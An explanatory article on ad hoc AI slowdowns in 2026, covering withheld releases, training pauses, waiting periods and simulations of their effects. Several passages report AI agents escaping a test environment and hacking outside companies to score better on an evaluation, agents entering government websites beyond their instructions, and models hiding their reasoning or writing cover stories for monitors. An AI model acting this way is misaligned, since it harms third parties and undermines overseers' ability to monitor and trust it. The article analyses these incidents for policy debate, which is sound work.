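# Ad hoc AI slowdowns: why delayed releases and pauses often fail or backfire

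## What an ad hoc AI slowdown is and how to tell whether it worked

An ad hoc AI slowdown is a delay or pause in developing or releasing artificial intelligence (AI) that a single company or government decides on for the case at hand, without a standing rule that binds other companies or governments. An early example came in 2019, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months. Since then, developers have halted training, restricted access to a model that misbehaved in a test, and promised to stop if a future model proves too dangerous. Governments have forced finished services offline at short notice.

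In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the commentator Siegler (2026) compared the industry's mood in August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. The comparison is imperfect, as Siegler conceded, because racing drivers obey a common rule and the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. People disagree about whether improvised pauses improve safety at all, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the work stops.

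### From research to release

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Developing one starts with capabilities research, in which developers experiment with designs, data and training methods, mostly on small models, to learn how to improve the next large one. They then pretrain the large model for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and gains most of its general knowledge. The developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. At this stage the model learns to act as an agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person guiding each step.

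The public sees the release date but none of this. It also doesn't see internal deployment, the company's own use of the model, which usually begins before release and can go on without one. Staff use the new model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor, so the last stages of developing one model feed into the first stages of developing the next.

A developer can stop at any stage. It can put off pretraining, break off reinforcement learning, restrict a model's internal use, or decline to release a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI restricted internal use of a research prototype that had broken out of a test environment and, together with a released model, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it had "deactivated,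 encrypted, and restricted" the prototype.

Research is harder to stop, because it consists of many small experiments that run on the same chips as customer service and safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways a regulator could limit it. One is to require a company to spend, say, 70 per cent of its computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves less for experiments. Another is to make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since adopted a waiting period of this type as an experiment, but set it at 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

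### Four kinds of slowdown

In a withheld release, the developer finishes a model but keeps it from the public or gives it only to chosen users. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Withholding a model does not by itself stop a company from using it in-house or training the next one.

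In a training pause, the developer stops a run or does not begin one, which delays the next model unless the developer makes up the time elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ABC News reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in September, a week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont, the company had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

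When one government orders a slowdown, the developer no longer decides. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. Such orders count as ad hoc even though a state issues them because, as Nolan described it, the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

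The remaining kind of slowdown is a promise to stop at a threshold, which slows nothing at the time a company makes it. The company names a level of danger in advance and promises to halt, or to add safeguards before continuing, if a model reaches that level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cyberattack, Critical means that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused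 internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The promise had become something close to a training pause, and the kinds of slowdown often overlap in this way.

| When | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Release of the full GPT-2 | About nine months | Misuse, such as mass-produced fake news |
| October 2022 | US government | Sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | In force since, with changes | National security |
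| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | Privacy and missing age checks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Development at the Critical level without sufficient safeguards | Standing promise | Risk of severe harm |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Open-ended | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Mid-2026 | US government | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Export controls |
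| Mid-2026 | US government | Full rollout of GPT-5.6 | Staggered, in restricted tiers | Capabilities like those of the suspended Anthropic models |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training, and part of the work on Astra | For Astra, until the right safeguards were in place | The Hugging Face break-in; possible Critical cyber capability |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until OpenAI was confident of additional safeguards | Agents that exceeded their instructions |
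| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when announced | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Until at least January 2027 | Safety and security, with no incident behind it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier-advancing model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | A first step towards a limit on self-improvement |

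OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents in which its own agents had got out of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the November delay was proactive, Lotz reported. A company that stops after a break-in has a definite fault to repair and can tell when it is fixed. The results of a precautionary delay are harder to judge, because the company has to decide for itself what would count as enough.

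### Judging a slowdown against what would have happened anyway

When a company stops for six weeks and then resumes, judging whether the pause made the world safer means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so evaluators have to reconstruct it from the developer's earlier schedule, the speed of its rivals and the safety work it had already planned. Siegler's account of August 2026 shows why this is difficult. He relayed suspicions that the laboratories may have run out of computing capacity or wanted to limit their spending. If either was true, some of the training would have been delayed anyway, and the pause accounts only for the rest of the delay.

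Three questions make the comparison definite:

1. Did dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would have?
2. Did safety improve in the time gained?
3. Did others behave better or worse because of the slowdown?

The first question is whether the slowdown delayed a capability's first arrival anywhere in the world, at any company, released or not. Suppose a leading developer pauses for eight weeks while a rival three weeks behind keeps going. The capability then arrives only three weeks late. A postponed launch is weak evidence of delay, because a model that a company has built and is using internally has already arrived. Lifland and colleagues also focus on development rather than release, defining pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level "are developed within a given jurisdiction". Their definition covers a single jurisdiction, though, and a delay within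 one country need not be a delay everywhere.

On the second question, Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. In March of that year, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks this made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying alignment (the problem of making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend) on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

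The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted another commentator who had a similar change of mind. The commentator thought a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six more months might now be decisive because AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much. Both arguments are persuasive about laboratory work but weaker about other uses of the time. Legislators and outside evaluators could have used extra months in 2023 as well, and Amodei lists public deliberation among the benefits of pacing today. Even if extra time is valuable, a company may not use it well, and the same safety work might have gone ahead without a pause.

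The third question arises because developers watch one another. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each stands to gain by carrying on while the others wait. One developer's pause can lead rivals to pause too, or to accept common rules they would otherwise have resisted. The developer can also lose customers to them and give them a reason to hurry.

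A slowdown fails if it has little effect on either when dangerous capabilities arrive or the level of safety. It backfires if it makes the world less safe or the race more intense. Backfiring is harder to prove, because a rival that launches a model during someone else's pause may have planned the launch for months. A critic has to show that the pause changed what the rival did. Mixed results will also be common. For example, a slowdown might delay a dangerous capability by a month but also lead a competitor to cut its testing short to exploit the gap. Whether the slowdown worked then depends on the size of each effect.

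A pause can also do what its makers intended without slowing AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gave the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for acting. The company responded by strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment. A company in that position might close the gaps in its test environments within a month, while its researchers prepare the next training run and then make up the lost weeks. The security hole would be gone, and the next model would arrive when it would have arrived anyway. If the repair would otherwise have come later or not at all, the pause improved safety and so did not fail. But it would not be evidence that the company can slow the field, or that it tried to.

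### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, most slowdowns concerned a single product and had little to do with the wider pace of AI. Two developments changed that. First, AI systems had begun to do a large part of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which raised the prospect of progress too fast for anyone to check. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation.

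A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option.

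The number of signatures rose from 1,171 in an early version to 1,324 in a later count cited by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In one tally that thezvi reproduced, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's, while SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent. These shares are small, and the signatories are not a random sample of their colleagues. Their seniority matters more, because many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown had said publicly that the means to do it properly did not exist.

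Amodei went further on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower progress now. Amodei gave two grounds. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay set out three steps:

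- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can verify its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

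Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm this. It does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for a slower pace but calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

The heads of rival laboratories backed the first essay within nine hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). About an hour after it appeared, Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. None of the endorsements defined "slow", and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show they agreed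 on its meaning. Some observers also doubted the motives behind the call. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that it came from the company then winning the race.

That same night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the public would know that they had only wanted favourable regulation. Each company later slowed down on terms it set itself. Within two weeks OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models, though after an incident of its own, and in November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

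## Deciding what to hold back: the release or the research

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training. Only the pause directly affected when its next model would arrive. Withholding a finished model is the older method, and it is easier because the company can keep working with the model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. The company therefore published at first only a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model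 on 5 November. Between these stages, it shared the larger versions with selected researchers, who studied how people might misuse them.

Meanwhile, outsiders built their own versions. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced a full-size copy in June but decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy on 22 August and estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Anyone could download their model nearly eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

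When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's detector identified about 95 per cent of the model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The staged release may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent. The Brown copy supports the second explanation, since it had been online for eleven weeks without any visible flood of fake news, though that is a short trial.

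The staged release of GPT-2 did not affect OpenAI's research. In May 2020, six months after the last stage, the company described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The delay gave researchers nine months to study a new kind of risk and set a precedent for considering risks before publishing. It did not postpone the capability, which already existed by February 2019.

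### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic was worried about a more concrete danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to make it generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to large technology and security firms, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

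The head start helped defenders. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of its Firefox browser. But at the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the value of the head start depended on how long it lasted.

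OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, on 23 April, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found its skill at cyberattacks close to that of Mythos Preview. OpenAI relied on safeguards rather than restricting who could use the model, so the protection that Anthropic's restraint offered the public now depended partly on those safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test whether their final version worked.

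Most Anthropic employees could work with an early version of the model from late February, about six weeks before the announcement. The company eventually found a way to sell models of this class to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser safeguards.

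### What goes on while the public waits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that safety testing just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks of AI. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI developer uses each product to build the next one.

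Anthropic's Model 2 shows that a company can keep a model from customers, for whatever reason, and still use it in research. Anthropic disclosed the unreleased model in August 2026, and 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) quoted the company as having no current plans to release it. Staff nonetheless used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. On a test built from Anthropic's real research tasks, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time, eight points more than Mythos Preview, while the company's human researchers managed 85 per cent. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the one Mythos Preview had made.

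A model kept inside a company may also run with fewer precautions. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before a model is deployed internally, automated monitoring of how staff use it, and sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which a model can run code without reaching other systems).

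Withholding a release also frees computing power. Serving a popular model to customers takes many chips, which the company could instead use for experiments, training, or running more copies of the model for its own staff. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage that cites a leaked investor letter from the fund Situational Awareness. By the letter's estimate, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude in the world, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and more than 70 per cent of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and this internal use.

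These figures don't prove that withholding models caused the shift. Anthropic released several models in the same period, and internal use would have grown anyway as the models became more useful to researchers. Withholding a release also frees less computing power than it seems to, because customers keep using the older models. The company frees only the extra computing power the new model would have needed, and it gives up revenue that might have paid for more chips later. For a few months, though, withholding a release speeds up research instead of slowing it.

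*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing the development of the next generation of AI while giving the public more AI to use, which is almost the opposite of withholding a release. In its illustration, a company that is not pacing itself spends 66 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. Under pacing, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to customers.

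### Measuring the internal-public gap

Until November 2026, it was mostly guesswork how far a company's internal models were ahead of those available outside it. Over eleven weeks from August to October, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data on released and unreleased models. The public part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

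The index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number per model. It borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting ability and difficulty values to all the known scores places models on a common scale, even if they never took the same tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Anthropic's version adds many private benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with those of the public index. The figures that circulated in August also appear to use a different scale from METR's November figures.

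In METR's data, the newest internal model, Model 4, scored 178.6, as 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reported. The public Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Model 4 was therefore about four points ahead of the best public model, but the gap depends heavily on the date of the comparison. To address this, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculated the gap for every day from late February, when most staff gained access to the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they gained access to Model 4. The average was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was rolled back, and another adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

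*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so a 5-point gap is roughly nine weeks of progress. At half that rate, which is about how fast METR thinks Anthropic was advancing before October 2025, the same gap would have been worth four months. In the same chart, dprkay also found two internal models that were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, ahead of public models with the same date. Brinton's average is larger because it includes the months in which Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview.

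Part of any such gap is the time it takes to test a model and prepare it for sale. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after they had appeared in the model's system card. A version of the model therefore existed for more than six weeks before the public could read about it, without any declared slowdown. A fair estimate of how much withholding adds to the gap would subtract this ordinary delay, but nobody has published one.

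The index has other limits. Most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check, and a model may gain more on those than in open-ended research. The margins of error are wide. The data cover only one company, so they don't show the size of the gap at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The score also doesn't account for how much people can afford to run the model. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) compares one research run at Anthropic, which produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 hours, with the most a $200-a-month subscriber could get in the same time, about 3 million. By that measure, insiders' advantage is larger than the index suggests.

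The gap also affects what outsiders can know. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out, and notes that the newest ones raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9. dprkay is less sure, having found that a jump followed by a milder acceleration fits the data points quite well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's own estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

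Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable motive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the public missed as a result. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version that METR read, the company called it plausible that the speed-up was already more than double. This mattered because a doubling was one of the conditions for a risk threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning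 threshold.

More disclosure would be of limited help. Cotra (2026) observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. A public release doesn't solve this problem, but it lets thousands of independent researchers test the model themselves.

When a company withholds a line of models and later releases it, the public sees a larger jump in ability. By Anthropic's estimate, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line, while Opus 4.7, the model ordinary customers got that spring, was only one point above it. Fable 5 then brought the Mythos class to everyone. Staff had worked with that level of ability for months and had seen it grow, while schools, employers, regulators and the maintainers of small software projects had much less time to adjust.

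### Staff who would keep the models inside

Many people who work with the unreleased models want the gap to remain or widen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. According to Parekh's summary of the report, many employees no longer believed that their company's most capable models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard to contain. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them.

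Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from misuse, but the models would still be helping to develop their successors. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but did not say the same about its research.

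### Tying internal use to public release

On the same day, Brinton proposed closing the gap from the other side by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research. Brinton admits that this alone would not be enough to pace AI. The podcaster Patel (2026) offered a more detailed version on 2 December in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Amodei had suggested making waiting periods like Anthropic's a legal requirement, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Patel would also require the model to be in public use throughout the waiting period, which would last at least 90 days.

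The argument depends on whether customer use or internal use is more dangerous. Patel reasons that if a company doubts its monitors would catch a model helping a stranger build a weapon, it can hardly trust them to notice a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. Any flaw they miss could then pass to a more capable successor. Anthropic's own Risk Report gives this some support, since it judges a misaligned model less likely to cause catastrophic harm in customers' hands than in internal use.

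Patel also expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. A public launch takes work that research doesn't need, such as building filters and interfaces, legal review and training the model to design slides. Each new release may also provoke a political reaction, especially once models start to replace whole jobs. And the revenue from today's customers looks small compared with what a company could gain by reaching far more powerful AI first. A company that follows these incentives would release less and less of what it has.

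The first argument for withholding a release is that safeguards against misuse take time. Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor is only partly true. A public model has to resist millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks trying to trick it into helping with a bioweapon. A company knows its own researchers, and they have no such aim, so a model can be unfit for the public and still behave well in a laboratory. But Patel's proposal allows for this difference, because it does not require releasing a model without safeguards. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos for AI research once the public had been using Fable, the version with safeguards, for 90 days. Anthropic could launch Fable 5.1 without perfect filters by setting them to err on the side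 of caution, though they would then block some harmless requests.

A developer can also give defenders a head start without using the model for its own research in the meantime. Anthropic could have run Project Glasswing exactly as it did and kept Mythos Preview out of its own capabilities research until the public had a version. The same delay would then have helped defenders and slowed the company's research. But under this rule, every extra week of patching or safeguard work would also hold up the company's research by a week. A developer in a close race might launch too early in order to start the 90 days sooner, and the rule would then have made the world less safe. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to approve the safeguards before the 90 days began.

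The clearest advantage of secrecy is that rivals cannot copy a model they cannot query. Once a model is public, competitors can distill it by training their own models on its answers. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign developers could not use them to speed up their own work during the waiting period. Those developers could still collect answers on everything else. For a country trying to keep its lead, distillation is the proposal's most serious drawback, and it grows with the length of the waiting period.

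The benefits are also less certain than Patel suggests. AdamYedidia, who found the essay persuasive overall, doubted that a period of public use without incident shows that a model is safe to use on its successor. Customers seldom give a model control of a data centre or let it alter another model's training, so 90 uneventful days would reveal little about how it behaves when it has both powers. They would reveal more about ordinary faults and give outside researchers a current model to study.

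Such a rule must also define when two models count as the same. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a company could release an early or weakened one while its researchers used the best. Inspectors would need records of which model ran on which chips and for whom. Dean and Larsen propose such logs to verify how companies divide their computing power, and suggest that the same logs could verify waiting periods.

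## Estimating how much time a pause buys

A developer that stops training for six weeks usually delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks. Its researchers can make up most of the time through other work and lose only a few days. Other restrictions cause delays longer than the restrictions themselves, because they slow research that would have sped up later research. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay and a two-week waiting period. Forecasters soon estimated that the waiting period, if the company kept it in place, would buy several times as much time as the six-week delay.

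### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its learned parameters). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its progress on safety is not satisfactory by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety projects.

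*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He reasoned that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full text of the 14-day waiting period. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and staff can continue capabilities research with the previous model in the meantime. Amodei, who wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

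### What the forecasters found

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, maintains a computer simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate the effect of the pretraining delay and of waiting periods. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the waits would delay superintelligence. Dean and Larsen, whose plan for reallocating computing power also came from the AI Futures Project, roughly estimated the effect of capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power.

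All the delays in the table are model outputs or rough estimates. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
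| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

Lifland gives medians, with a wide range of outcomes on either side, and thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low for the pretraining delay. The figures for waiting periods are probably too high for what Anthropic has promised. The 14-day estimates assume that the company keeps the waiting period in place throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland "generously" assumed a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every incremental improvement. Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance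 the frontier, and the company can end it. The table also leaves out rivals, who could reach the same capability first.

### How the simulation works

The simulation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company can raise its effective compute by training on more chips or finding better methods. In most runs, better methods account for most of the progress.

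The simulated company passes through three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming. The forecasters start with METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. They extend that trend until AI can replace the company's entire coding staff, adjusting for changes in the supply of chips and labour and for the help AI already gives researchers.

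Automating research requires deciding which experiments to run as well as programming them. In the second stage, AI improves at what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers. This is the "full automation of AI research" in the table.

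In the third stage, AI improves itself and comes to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it do nearly all white-collar work. It may then become superintelligent, which the forecasters define as leading the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

The speed of this last stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the one before, even without more chips. Otherwise, the self-improvement gradually stops, and further progress requires more computing power.

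Dean and Larsen point out that any measure that slows AI must either reduce an input to development or make the company use its inputs less efficiently. The inputs they name are computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and human and AI labour. Anthropic's pretraining delay holds back computing power for training. Its 14-day wait lowers the quality of the AI labour available for research, and moving 100 employees reduces human labour. None of these steps limits computing power for experiments, and the pretraining delay could even increase it, because the chips meant for the training run can do other work until January.

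### Why a two-month wait can cost nearly five months

A waiting period can delay AI progress by more than its own length because each AI model helps to build the next. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability of the model researchers use, and that capability doubles every 3 months when they always use the newest model. Capability then grows sixteenfold in 12 months.

Suppose researchers may only use models that are at least 2 months old. At first, the model they use is 63 per cent as capable as the newest one, so research slows to 63 per cent of its previous speed. Models then improve more slowly, which narrows the gap between the newest model and the one in use. The growth rate eventually settles at about 72 per cent of what it was.

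The exact figure comes from a short equation. Let *k* be the monthly growth rate without a wait, which is 0.231 for a quantity that doubles every 3 months, and let *L* be the wait in months. The growth rate with the wait, *r*, then satisfies

*r* = *k* × e^(−*rL*)

For a 2-month wait, *r* is about 0.166, so capability doubles every 4.2 months instead of every 3. Four doublings then take 16.7 months instead of 12, a delay of 4.7 months.

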